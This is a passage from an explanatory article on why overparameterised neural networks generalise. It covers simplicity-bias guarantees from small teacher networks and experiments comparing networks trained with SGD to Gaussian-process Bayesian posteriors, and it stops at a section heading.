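Let *p* be the chance that one random draw of the student's weights computes the target. Here, "computes the target" means giving the right answer on essentially every possible input, which is stricter than agreeing on 100 test images. The next step uses guess and check because it produces a network drawn at random from the Bayesian posterior.

We can write down the whole sequence of guesses before collecting any training data. The target appears after about 1/*p* guesses on average. It fits every training set, so the search stops there if it hasn't stopped earlier. Guess and check therefore chooses from a list of about 1/*p* functions, however many the student could compute.

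Some functions on the list may be bad, with an error above ε on new inputs. A bad function labels one random example correctly with a probability below 1 − ε, and all *n* training examples with a probability below (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, which is at most e<sup>-εn</sup>. The chance that any bad function on the list fits the training data is then at most about

$$\frac{1}{p}\, e^{-\varepsilon n} = e^{\ln(1/p)\, -\, \varepsilon n}.$$

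This becomes small once *n* is larger than ln(1/*p*)/ε. The search may take longer than average, but a list ten times as long adds only ln 10, or 2.3, to the exponent. In the precise version by Buzaglo and colleagues, a random fitting network has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

$$n > \frac{\ln(1/p) + 3\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the worked case, ln(1/*p*) is at most 120 ln 3, or about 132 nats (units of natural logarithm). A classical argument that counts all the student's weight settings gives 1,100 ln 3, or about 1,208 nats. For an error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the new guarantee requires about 1,430 examples and the classical one about 12,100. As with the PAC-Bayes bound, nobody has to run the search, which would take about 10<sup>57</sup> guesses to find the target.

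The same reasoning shows how much of the volume of weights that fit a given training set belongs to networks with high error. With 5,000 examples in the worked case, networks with an error of 10 per cent or more almost certainly take up less than 10<sup>-26</sup> of that volume. This proves the volume hypothesis for targets with a small teacher, at least the part about how much space the good solutions occupy. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is best seen as a consequence of simplicity bias. They note that which fitting networks generalise well depends on the target as well as the training set.

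The result also suggests why P(S), the chance that random weights fit the training set, might be large enough for that PAC-Bayes bound to be useful. The target always fits the training set, so P(S) is at least *p*, and *p* is larger when the teacher is small.

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, used the same argument for a different kind of model, random trees of AND and OR gates. Suppose the smallest tree that computes the target has *L* gates and there are *n* input variables. An earlier theorem about such trees states that a large random tree computes the target with a probability of at least

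$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{8n}\right)^{L}.$$

The data needed therefore grow roughly as *L* ln *n*, and the size of the random tree does not matter. Berchenko suggests that targets of around 350,000 gates might be learnable from a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels each. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate that omits a constant. Putting the numbers into the proof and requiring 90 per cent accuracy gives a limit of about 12,000 gates.

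### Deeper networks

In a network with several hidden layers, switching off the extra units requires more weights to be zero. Each teacher unit must be disconnected from every extra unit in the previous layer, which takes one zero weight per pair. Buzaglo and colleagues found that far fewer zeros are needed if each unit also has a scaling factor, a single number that multiplies its incoming signal, because setting that number to zero switches off the whole unit. Common techniques such as batch normalisation add such factors.

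For example, if the teacher has 10 units per layer and the student has 1,000, the student has a million weights between two hidden layers. Copying the teacher constrains about 10,000 parameters in an ordinary network, but only about 2,100 in one with scaling factors. Adding scaling factors therefore makes small teachers much more probable, even though it doesn't let the student compute any new functions that matter here. Buzaglo and colleagues proved similar results for convolutional networks, where the number of channels (the separate feature maps in each layer) replaces the number of units.

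### Continuous weights

The counting argument works only if each weight can take a limited number of values. If weights can be any real number between −1 and 1, the chance that 22 weights exactly match particular values is zero, as is the chance that an outgoing weight is exactly zero, so all the copies together have no volume.

The remedy is to count near-copies of the teacher. If each copied weight may lie anywhere in an interval of width 0.01, it does so with a probability of 1/200, which lowers the log-probability by 5.3 nats. But near-copies are useful only if small changes to the teacher's weights barely change its outputs. A more sensitive teacher might need intervals a millionth wide, which would lower the log-probability by 14.5 nats per weight. Depth can increase this sensitivity. If each layer doubles a small disturbance, ten layers multiply it by about a thousand, and the intervals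 have to be about a thousand times narrower.

Buzaglo and colleagues handled continuous weights only in networks with one hidden layer, and only when the training examples lie at least a certain distance from the boundaries where the teacher's units or output change sign. For data with no such built-in gap, they found the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

In October 2026, Madhow and Wang extended the result to ReLU networks of any depth. In their version, each weight comes from a fixed range, and a network fits the training data if its outputs are within a small tolerance. To switch off an extra unit, they give it a strongly negative threshold term and keep its connections from the teacher's units close to zero, so its total input stays negative and it outputs exactly zero. Its outgoing weights and its connections from other extra units can then take any value.

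Call the teacher's width (units per layer) *w* and its depth (number of layers) *d*, and call the student's width *W* and its depth *D*. With *n* training examples, the error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors for the numbers of inputs and outputs. "Error" here means the chance that the output for a new input misses the target by more than the tolerance. The formula follows from the construction. In each of the *D* layers, about *wW* weights have to lie in narrow intervals, and the rest are free. The logarithm of how narrow these intervals must be grows in proportion to *d* in the worst case, because disturbances can grow exponentially with depth. For some unusually stable teachers, the factor *d* nearly disappears.

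If the teacher has width 10 and depth 3 and the student has width 1,000 and depth 10, *wdWD* is 300,000, while the student has about nine million weights. With the omitted factors included, the guarantee still requires well over 300,000 examples.

*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) covers networks with smooth units such as tanh, when the outputs are exact real numbers instead of class labels. It proves that, if the data has no noise, a random network that fits it exactly has zero generalization error once the number of examples exceeds the number of constrained dimensions. With tanh units, the worked case would need at most 121 examples, one more than its 120 constrained weights. This is because an exact real number carries far more information than a yes-or-no label, and each one typically removes a whole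 dimension from the set of weights that fit the data.

### Wrong labels

Real data sets contain mistakes, and a small teacher that computes the true rule does not fit a wrongly labelled example. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, studied networks whose weights are 0 or 1 and whose units output 0 or 1. They assumed that noise flips each label independently with probability ε. Given enough data, a random network that fits all the noisy labels has an error close to

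$$2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

on new examples with the same noise. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the error is about 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a network that knows the true rule. Measured against the true labels, the random network is wrong about 10 per cent of the time, as often as its training data were. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, because memorising the noise does some harm without ruining the network.

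The proof builds a larger teacher from two parts, one that computes the true rule and one that stores the flipped labels. Harel and colleagues showed that the second part can use slightly less than half a weight per training example when a tenth of the labels are wrong. The theorem requires at least 16 layers and widths that grow faster than the three-quarters power of the number of examples. For a million examples, that is more than 30,000 units per layer, which the authors concede may be impractical.

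Madhow and Wang use a similar construction with continuous weights, and their result holds even if an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. The extra part of the teacher adds a narrow spike to the output at each corrupted example. If *m* labels are corrupted, the bound on the error against the true rule becomes roughly *W*(*wD* + *m*)*d*/*n*. If a constant share ε of the labels is corrupted, the bound is of order *W*ε under suitable conditions. An error rate can't exceed 1, so for a student of width 1,000 this bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong. Their result covers more kinds of network than that of Harel and colleagues, but the bound is much looser.

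### Do real tasks have small teachers?

All these guarantees assume that a small network computes the target, at least approximately. This is a strong assumption in the worked case, where the teacher has ten inputs but only two hidden units. Its output depends only on two weighted sums of the inputs, so any change to the inputs that preserves both sums leaves the output the same. Buzaglo and colleagues reply that convolutional networks avoid this problem, since a colour image has only three input channels, and that many real data sets vary in far fewer directions than they have inputs.

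They also calculated how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the test error of real networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with a test error of about 30 per cent, the teacher could have an eighth as many channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. For the larger ResNet-50, with an error of about 25 per cent, it could have a twentieth as many channels and about 159,000 weights. Networks of that size can compute very complicated functions, so it is not absurd to assume that such a teacher exists. But nobody has produced one, and failing to train one would not show that none exists, because small networks are much harder to train than large ones.

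Dziugaite and Roy (2025), in *The Size of Teachers as a Measure of Data Complexity*, gave a shorter proof of the guarantee. To study the assumption, they defined a data set's complexity as the size of the smallest teacher that reaches each level of error. If that size grows as a power of the accuracy demanded, their bounds imply that error falls as a power of the number of training examples, as researchers observe in practice. By comparing the predicted and observed powers, they found evidence that teachers for standard benchmarks cannot be below a certain size. Measuring size at each level of error seems better than asking whether a perfect small teacher exists, since no network has zero test error even on handwritten digits.

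### Larger students and trained networks

The guarantees also weaken as the student gets larger. The table shows the worked case with the same two-unit teacher and wider students.

| Hidden units in student | Weights in student | Weights the copy constrains | Nats from counting copies | Nats from counting all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,100 | 120 | 132 | 1,208 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,020 | 1,121 | 12,085 |
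| 10,000 | 110,000 | 10,020 | 11,008 | 120,847 |

Even with 100 hidden units, the teacher's own weights account for only 24 of the 132 nats, and the rest comes from switching off the extra units. With 10,000 hidden units, guaranteeing a 10 per cent error takes about 110,000 examples for the same target. In practice, larger networks usually perform better on new data. The proofs explain why a larger network might do less harm than classical theory predicts, but not why it should help. Part of the growth in the number of examples required may come from a weakness in the proofs, which leave out the many copies in which extra units cancel out.

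None of these theorems is about SGD, which is their most important gap. Berchenko argues that the optimiser is not the main cause of simplicity bias, but acknowledges not having studied standard optimisers. Berchenko's theorem shows that good generalisation is possible without a standard optimiser, but SGD could still add a strong bias of its own that helps or hurts. Madhow and Wang call their own learning rule unrealistic, and cite a case in matrix factorisation where gradient methods can do better than random sampling. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that a training method can generalise badly only if it has a significant probability of ending up in the tiny part of the fitting volume where networks generalise badly. They leave open when practical methods do this.

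## Comparing trained networks with a Gaussian process, function by function

The proofs concern a network chosen at random from those that fit the training data, and they don't show whether SGD picks functions in similar proportions. This is hard to check because the posterior is hard to sample, since random weights almost never fit 10,000 labelled images. The error guarantee that Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated for a convolutional network on MNIST implies that the chance of a fit is about one in 10<sup>600</sup>. Their research group at Oxford instead calculated the posterior for an infinitely wide network, which is much easier than for a finite one, and compared it with the results of training an ordinary network many times.

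### A first comparison on Boolean functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues made the first such comparison in 2018, using their small network with seven binary inputs. They chose a fairly complex target function, with a Lempel-Ziv complexity of 84, and trained the network on random sets of 118 of the 128 possible inputs. Each training set leaves out ten inputs, so 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 functions fit it. For each function, they estimated the probability of finding it by training and the probability of finding it with a Gaussian process, and averaged each over a sample of training sets. The two averages agreed closely, with some scatter.

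Part of this agreement comes from averaging over training sets. A function that differs from the target on one input fits only the training sets that omit it, about 8 per cent of them. A function that differs on two inputs fits about 0.6 per cent, and one that differs on three fits about 0.04 per cent. Both averages must therefore fall steeply as the number of errors rises, even if the two methods have nothing else in common.

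Another weakness was that plain SGD did not reach zero training error on this task, so the experiments used two variants. One was Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and the other trained the network more on examples it had recently got wrong. A further weakness was that the match depended on the spread of random weights assumed in the Gaussian process. It was close with a spread of 10 and much worse with a spread of 1.

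They called the results promising and said the question needed much more work. They had also found that the weights of networks trained with SGD had about a tenth of the variance their Gaussian processes assumed, a possible sign of disagreement. One explanation they considered was that SGD favours better solutions than random sampling would.

### Counting trained networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues used larger networks and real data, and avoided the averaging problem by keeping the training set fixed. Their main experiment used MNIST images, with even digits labelled 0 and odd digits labelled 1. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and about 1.85 million weights. They trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images, in batches of 32, drawing new starting weights each time from a truncated normal distribution. Each run stopped at the first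 epoch with no training errors. They estimated $P_{SGD}(f|S)$ for each labelling $f$ of 100 test images as the share of runs that produced it.

They used the default batch size and learning rate from Keras, a standard software library, so they had not tuned the training to produce a match.

The experiments used two measures of error, or losses. Squared loss is the squared distance between the network's output and a target of 1 or −1. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, penalises confident wrong answers heavily. The loss had little effect on which functions SGD found, but it determined how the authors could calculate the posterior.

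### How the Gaussian process supplies the posterior

A network's output is a sum of contributions from the units in its last hidden layer. If the weights are random and the layer is very wide, the sum follows a bell curve. The outputs for two images are also correlated, more strongly if the architecture treats the images as similar. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the outputs for any two images, and it depends only on the architecture and the spread of the random weights. If the matrix **K** holds these covariances for a set of images, then the probability density of the outputs **y** is

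$$p(\mathbf{y}) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{y}^{T}\mathbf{K}^{-1}\mathbf{y}\right).$$

This distribution is the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues used nearly the same spread of weights for it as for the starting weights of their networks, so they had no free setting to adjust until it matched the trained networks. One might suspect that the 2018 comparison was adjusted in this way.

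For squared loss, they required the output for each training image to be close to its target, allowing a small random error with variance σ<sup>2</sup> = 0.002. The outputs for the test images then follow another joint bell curve, with mean and covariance

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} = \mathbf{K}_{ES}(\mathbf{K}_{SS}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{y}_S, \qquad \boldsymbol{\Sigma} = \mathbf{K}_{EE} - \mathbf{K}_{ES}(\mathbf{K}_{SS}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{K}_{SE}.$$

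*S* stands for the training images, *E* for the test images, and **y**<sub>S</sub> for the training targets. Each draw from this distribution gives 100 numbers. Replacing the positive numbers with 1 and the rest with 0 gives a function, and the appearances of each function were counted over a million draws.

For example, take one training image with a target of 1 and one test image. Suppose both outputs have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Once the training output is close to 1, the test output has a mean of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.6. It is positive in about 91 per cent of draws, so the posterior probability of label 1 is 0.91.

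This differs slightly from the posterior as originally defined, which requires only correct training labels. Under that definition, the training output in the example can be any positive number, and the test output is positive about 80 per cent of the time instead of 91. The squared-loss calculation also differs from the training runs, because SGD stopped as soon as every training label was right, when some outputs could still be far from 1 or −1. Mingard and colleagues believe these differences are small.

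For cross-entropy, the experiments used the original definition, which is harder to calculate because no convenient formula gives the probability that 10,000 correlated outputs all have the right signs. Expectation propagation (EP) approximates this probability by replacing each strict condition, such as "this output is positive", with a bell-shaped weighting. For each weighting in turn, EP temporarily puts the strict condition back and adjusts the weighting to give the same mean and variance as the strict condition. After enough rounds the weightings stop changing. The total probability is then easy to work out, because multiplying bell curves gives another bell curve.

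Applying EP to the 10,000 training labels gives P(S), and applying it to the training labels together with a particular set of 100 test labels gives P(f). The posterior probability of f is P(f)/P(S). In the two-image example, the chance that both outputs are positive is 0.398 and the chance that the training output is positive is 0.5, so the ratio is again about 0.80.

EP ranks functions fairly well but estimates their probabilities less reliably. In 2018 the group thought its estimates were too high, but by 2020 they had concluded that they were usually too low. To correct for this, they multiplied all the EP probabilities in an experiment by a constant that made the posteriors of the functions found by training sum to 1. This assumes that training had found nearly every function with a substantial posterior probability. They also calculated EP posteriors only for functions that training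 had found, so this comparison could not directly reveal a probable function that SGD never reaches. The squared-loss experiments are better evidence because they sample both distributions independently.

### The result on handwritten digits

About 10<sup>30</sup> functions fit the training data, but with squared loss the same few dozen carried 90 per cent of the probability under both SGD and the Gaussian process posterior. For functions that appeared often enough to plot, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 per cent of the SGD runs and 99.96 per cent of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the posterior.

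The plotted functions cover a much narrower range of probabilities than the full set. Mingard and colleagues did not compare probabilities for functions that appeared fewer than ten times, because the counts were too noisy. In a million runs, that leaves probabilities between 10<sup>-5</sup> and 1. Agreement to within a factor of ten over that range is good, but as shown earlier, differences of that size can more than double the average test error.

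The figures also show one clear departure from proportional sampling. About 2.3 per cent of the SGD runs, or 23,000, ended at functions that never appeared among the million posterior draws. Chance is unlikely to explain this. The 913 shared functions accounted for all but about 400 of the posterior draws, so those draws contained at most about 1,300 different functions. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, the total probability of the functions a sample missed is about equal to the share of draws that produced a function seen only once. Here that share is at most 0.13 per cent. By this estimate, SGD ended at functions outside the posterior sample at least 17 times as often as it would under proportional sampling. The two distributions still agree on most of the probability, but SGD spreads more of its runs over rare functions than the Gaussian process does.

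The experiment counted functions, so it gives no direct evidence about how often SGD reaches particular settings of the weights. *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*, a post by one of the paper's authors, introduced the results to AI alignment researchers. A reviewer's comment below the post presents them as evidence for a stronger claim, that the final weights are distributed roughly like random weights that happen to fit the training data. But SGD could find each function roughly in proportion to its volume while always stopping in one small region of that volume, such as the part closest to the starting weights, and the counts of functions would be the same.

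### Clothing, film reviews and radar signals

Mingard and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other data sets. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, which they divided into one group of shirts, coats and bags and another of trousers, dresses and shoes. IMDb contains film reviews, which the network had to classify as positive or negative. The ionosphere data describe each radar return with 34 numbers. The table gives the squared-loss results, including the share of each method's probability that belongs to functions that both methods found.

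| Data and network | Training error on test set | Posterior error on test set | Training probability on shared functions | Posterior probability on shared functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional with pooling | 2.01% | 2.00% | over 99% | over 99% |
| IMDb, LSTM | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| Ionosphere, fully connected | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |

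The near-perfect match on Fashion-MNIST is for a single function, which both methods found more than 99 per cent of the time. Their agreement on one labelling out of 10<sup>30</sup> is remarkable, but it does not show whether the probabilities of less common functions also match.

A more informative experiment on the same data added max-pooling, a step that keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of the image, to the convolutional network. The most probable function with one error then became more probable both in the posterior and among networks trained with Adam, and the average error of the trained networks fell from 2.25 to 1.96 per cent. If the architecture determines which functions training finds, changing it should move both probabilities in the same direction, and it did. These results use cross-entropy and EP, so the sizes of the increases are less certain than their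 direction.

The match was looser on the other two data sets. One consisted of reviews, which an LSTM, a network that processes sequences, read one word at a time. The LSTM was slow to train, and the squared-loss comparison used only 2,200 training runs and 26,000 posterior draws. With samples this small, many functions would appear in one and not the other by chance. The experiment already used only 50 test reviews and left out the most common words so that some functions would appear more than once.

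On the ionosphere data, the Gaussian process found almost everything that Adam found, but more than half of the posterior probability belonged to functions that did not appear in the training runs. More runs might have found some of them. There were only 301 training examples, and the posterior favoured accurate functions less strongly than for the image data. The trained networks made fewer errors on average than functions drawn from the posterior, the reverse of the main MNIST result.

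These two data sets also needed the largest corrections to the EP probabilities, a factor of 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the LSTM, compared with 3.59 for MNIST. The stated justification for the correction applies when the shared functions have nearly all the posterior probability in the squared-loss experiment, but the table gives their share as 43.1 and 54.1 per cent for these data sets. The cross-entropy results for both therefore show that functions with higher posteriors tend to appear more often in training, but not that a function's posterior probability equals its probability of appearing in training.

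### Functions with many errors

SGD and sampling from the posterior hardly ever find a function that gets half the test images wrong, so such functions were constructed to estimate their posterior probabilities. A chosen number of the correct labels for the 100 test images were flipped at random, and EP was used to calculate the posterior probability of the result. This was done for 20 random labellings at each level of error.

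The average logarithm of the posterior fell almost linearly as the number of errors rose, so each extra error divided the typical probability by a similar factor. Bad functions are so numerous that this decline has to be very steep for the posterior to favour good functions overall. For example, about 10<sup>29</sup> labellings have exactly 50 errors, so their average posterior must be below 10<sup>-31</sup> to keep their combined probability under 1 per cent.

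These estimates are rough. Multiplying the average posterior at each error level by the number of functions at that level, then adding the results, gives about 0.1 instead of 1. The paper describes this as encouraging, given that the probabilities vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Functions with the same number of errors also differ greatly in probability, because some images are much easier to misclassify than others. In the squared-loss experiment, the most probable function had one error, although the EP estimates gave a typical one-error function a lower probability than the function with none.

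Functions this rare have no training frequencies to compare with these figures, but Mingard and colleagues conjecture that the training probability falls in the same way. It must fall to some extent, because the probabilities of all the 50-error functions add up to at most 1, which limits their average to about 10<sup>-29</sup>. But if one of these functions had a posterior probability of 10<sup>-80</sup> and a training probability of 10<sup>-40</sup>, SGD would favour it by a factor of 10<sup>40</sup> and the experiment would still give the same results. The experiment shows a close match only for common, accurate functions, so extending it to rare, inaccurate ones is an extrapolation.

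### How surprising is the agreement?

The authors stress how widely the probabilities range. An average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability of about 10<sup>-30</sup>, while the functions in the main plot are above 10<sup>-5</sup>, and SGD finds these same high-probability functions. This fairly answers the complaint that agreement to within a factor of ten is loose.

However, accuracy alone explains much of the reduction from 10<sup>30</sup> functions to a few dozen. Both methods get about 98 of the 100 images right, and only about 167,000 labellings have three or fewer errors, so any two methods that generalise this well will mostly choose from the same small set. Within that set, SGD and the Gaussian process favour the same few dozen functions with similar probabilities, and this agreement is the evidence specific to the posterior.

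Even this narrower agreement may have a fairly ordinary cause. The probability that a trained network would misclassify a test image varied by many orders of magnitude between images, and a small number of hard images caused most of the errors. The errors were also nearly independent, in that getting one hard image wrong did not noticeably change a network's chance of getting another wrong. Multiplying the probabilities for the individual images therefore gave values close to the measured probability of a whole function, for both SGD and the Gaussian process.

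Suppose, for example, that a test set has only three hard images. The posterior misclassifies them with probabilities 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and SGD with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Both always classify the other images correctly. If errors on different images are independent, these numbers determine the probabilities of all eight possible functions.

| Images misclassified | Posterior probability | Training probability |
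|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| First | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| First and second | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| First and third | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Second and third | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| All three | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The two methods' probabilities agree to within a factor of two for all eight functions, but these agreements all follow from three pairs of numbers, so they are not eight separate pieces of evidence. Ten hard images would give 1,024 functions, about as many as SGD and the Gaussian process actually had in common, and all of those comparisons would follow from ten pairs. The function-by-function comparison may therefore mainly show that SGD and the Gaussian process have trouble with the same images. Mingard and colleagues found that the two methods' error probabilities for individual images agreed fairly well, especially for the hardest images, and they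 think this helps to explain the agreement between whole functions.

SGD and the posterior misclassify similar sets of images, as even unrelated methods might when digits are badly written, but the probabilities of error are also similar. Even closely related methods don't always agree this well. The neural tangent kernel, for example, missed functions with more than a fifth of the posterior probability. That comparison is the closest thing to a control in the paper. Testing a quite different kind of classifier would better show how much of the agreement is special to SGD and the posterior.

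Independent errors also mean that the trained networks did not fall into distinct groups that extended the training data in different ways. If half had learned one rule and half another, their mistakes would have been correlated. MNIST therefore doesn't test whether SGD divides its runs between rival rules in proportion to their volumes. An ideal test would use data that two clearly different rules both fit.

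### Small test sets

With 100 test images, a single hard one can noticeably change the results. A repeat of the MNIST experiment with a second set of 100 images, using Adam and cross-entropy, gave much the same correlation, but the function with no errors was considerably more probable than before. Another run used squared loss, 50 test images and larger batches. Its average error was 2.64 per cent for SGD and 3.22 per cent for the posterior, whereas SGD had the higher error in the main experiment. Small differences in average error on one test set are therefore weak evidence of which method generalises better.

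Larger test sets would need far too many training runs. The authors suggest using the independence of errors to estimate the probabilities of the most common functions on a large set from those on smaller sets. This is reasonable if the independence also holds for the larger set, but they checked it only for common functions on 100 images.

All the tasks had two classes. Merging ten digits into odd and even hides some disagreements, since a network that mistakes a 3 for a 5 still correctly labels it odd. Using ten labels would make the test more detailed, but each function would appear less often.

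### The infinite-width objection

The Gaussian process gives the posterior of an infinitely wide network, but the trained networks had finite width. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the comparison therefore does not apply to practical networks. If they are right, the experiment did not compare SGD with the posterior of the finite network it trained. That posterior could differ from the Gaussian process's, and SGD's distribution over functions could differ from both.

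The Oxford group had some evidence that the approximation was good. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues took ten MNIST images, drew ten million sets of random weights for a network with two hidden layers of 784 units, and counted how often each labelling appeared. The frequencies matched those from the Gaussian process very closely. Mingard and colleagues later used somewhat wider layers in their main experiment.

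But a good match on ten images may not carry over to 10,000. If P(S) is about 10<sup>-600</sup>, its natural logarithm is about −1,400, and a 1 per cent error in that logarithm changes P(S) by a factor of about a million. Much of the error may cancel when P(f) is divided by P(S), because both calculations use the same 10,000 training images, but the ten-image test cannot show whether it does.

Better evidence comes from an experiment without a Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues returned to the network with seven binary inputs, whose hidden layers have only 40 units. They drew ten billion sets of random weights and kept those that correctly labelled the 32 training inputs, out of 128 possible inputs. This gives the finite network's own posterior, with only sampling error. For seven target functions, functions' probabilities under this posterior correlated with their probabilities under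 SGD and were of similar size.

SGD with cross-entropy found the most probable functions about twice as often as their posterior probabilities would predict. The paper describes this difference as small compared with the whole range of probabilities, but notes that it can still have a significant effect on the average error because one function dominates. If the correct function has a posterior probability of 0.4 and SGD finds it with probability 0.8, the chance of ending at some other function falls from 60 per cent to 20.

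The same experiment showed that EP's probabilities were about right for the simplest targets but much too low for more complex ones. For the most complex targets, sampling from the EP posterior never produced the same function twice. The squared-loss Gaussian process did better, which is another reason to put more weight on the squared-loss results. However, even the most complex targets were fairly simple, because the experiment could only use functions that random weights produce often enough to count.

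The question is still open for larger networks. Mingard and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which Gaussian processes and trained networks had similar test errors on standard image data, but they also cite Wenzel and co-authors, who approximated the posterior of finite networks with a different sampling method and found larger differences from SGD.

### Generalising at all, and generalising better

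Unlike finite networks, infinite ones are known not to learn features. Training an infinite network does not change how similar the hidden-layer activity is for any two images. A finite network can learn, for example, to produce similar activity for two very different pictures of a trouser leg, and can then reuse what it has learned on another task.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues accept that this matters in practice but don't think it explains why networks generalise at all. They take that question from the statistician Leo Breiman, who asked in 1995 why neural networks with so many parameters don't overfit. Gaussian processes can also fit random labels, yet they generalise nearly as well as trained networks on standard data, without using SGD or learning features. Whatever prevents overfitting is therefore probably something the two have in common. Mingard and colleagues think anyone who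 attributes generalisation to a special property of SGD would have to show that other ways of fitting the data lead to significantly worse functions.

This is a good argument that SGD is not needed for reasonable generalisation on tasks like these. It is weaker support for the claim that SGD samples from the posterior, since two methods can both generalise well and still choose different functions. The argument is also weaker for tasks where learned features make a large difference.

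In the MNIST experiments, the same network was trained with four variants of SGD, using cross-entropy loss and batches of 128. All four produced functions in rough proportion to their posterior probabilities, but the average error was 1.02 per cent with RMSprop, 1.23 with Adadelta, 2.20 with Adam and 2.63 with Adagrad. The posterior was the same in all four cases, so the optimiser alone changed the error by a factor of about two and a half. Differences of this size matter a good deal for tuning. But when the authors say that SGD is not the main source of inductive bias, they are addressing why networks generalise at all, and the differences matter very little to that question.

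## Why gradient descent might follow volume, and where the match weakens

SGD moves downhill from a random starting point without measuring how much of parameter space each function occupies, so it is surprising that on MNIST it seems to find functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Researchers have suggested several reasons for this. Each applies only under certain conditions, and the match should fail where those conditions don't hold.

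### Larger regions and larger catchments

The simplest explanation for why SGD might favor functions with larger volumes is that they have larger basins of attraction. A function's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which SGD ends at that function. Mingard and colleagues argue that if functions' volumes vary over many orders of magnitude, the sizes of their basins should vary with them, because the other influences on SGD are unlikely to be as large.

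Suppose the shape of the landscape can make a function's basin of attraction up to a hundred times larger or smaller than the function's volume would suggest. A function with 10<sup>20</sup> times the volume of another will still attract at least 10<sup>16</sup> times as many starting points. But if it has only three times the volume, either function could attract more.

This argument predicts that SGD's chance of finding a function correlates with the function's volume, which is weaker than proportional sampling. If basins of attraction grew as the square root of volume, functions would rank in the same order under SGD and the posterior, but SGD would find a function with a million times the volume of another only a thousand times as often. The match on MNIST is closer to proportional than the argument requires.

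Mingard and colleagues think evolution may be a better analogy. RNA molecules fold into shapes, and far more genetic sequences produce some shapes than others. Schaper and Louis described what they called the "arrival of the frequent", in which evolution reaches shapes with probabilities roughly proportional to their share of all sequences. A population that tries a thousand new sequences per generation will almost immediately find a shape that one sequence in a thousand produces. It will need about a billion generations to find one that only one sequence in a trillion produces, and by then it may have settled on the common shape, even if the rare one is fitter. Shapes found in natural RNA fit this pattern.

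The analogy suits the MNIST experiments because each run stopped at the first epoch with no training errors, so the result depended on which fitting function SGD reached first. But mutations are random, whereas a gradient points in a particular direction. The analogy explains the match only if SGD finds each function about as often as a random search does, which is close to what needs explaining. Mingard and colleagues say the analogy needs further exploration.

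### Noise that settles into the posterior

Another explanation comes from physics. Imagine adding a small random push to every step of gradient descent, with the same average strength in every direction. The weights then behave like a particle in a warm fluid, and the Langevin equation describes their motion:

$$d\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW .$$

Here *L* is the loss, *dW* is the random push, and *T* is a temperature that sets its strength. After enough time, the probability of finding the weights near θ stops changing and follows the Boltzmann distribution:

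$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-L(\theta)/T}.$$

If *L* is the negative logarithm of the product of the likelihood and the prior, and *T* is 1, this distribution is exactly the Bayesian posterior. A function's probability is the total probability of all the weights that compute it, so functions with a large volume of low-loss weights are the most probable.

SGD is already noisy because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. *Learning Capacity* (2023) treats the learning rate divided by the batch size as SGD's temperature, since larger steps amplify the noise and larger batches average it out. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), drawing on work by Mandt and co-authors, gives conditions under which SGD settles into a tempered posterior, a posterior at a temperature other than 1. The steps must be small, the batches must be much smaller than the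 training set, and the noise must be roughly the same in all directions and for nearby weights.

Real batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Mingard and colleagues cite analyses by Smith and Le, Mandt and others which imply that this prevents SGD from converging exactly to the posterior. With squared loss, batch noise also vanishes wherever the network fits every example exactly, because the gradient of every batch is then zero.

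Unlike the basin and first-arrival arguments, this one needs training to reach a steady state. Mingard and colleagues warn that this may take too long to be practical, and they stopped most of their own runs early. When they continued training with Adagrad until it had completed 64 epochs without training errors, the results matched the posterior about as well as they did without the extra training. They also note that plain gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step and so has no batch noise, generalises nearly as well as SGD when it can fit the data. Settling into a Boltzmann distribution is therefore unlikely to be the main reason trained networks generalise.

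### A case where gradient descent samples exactly

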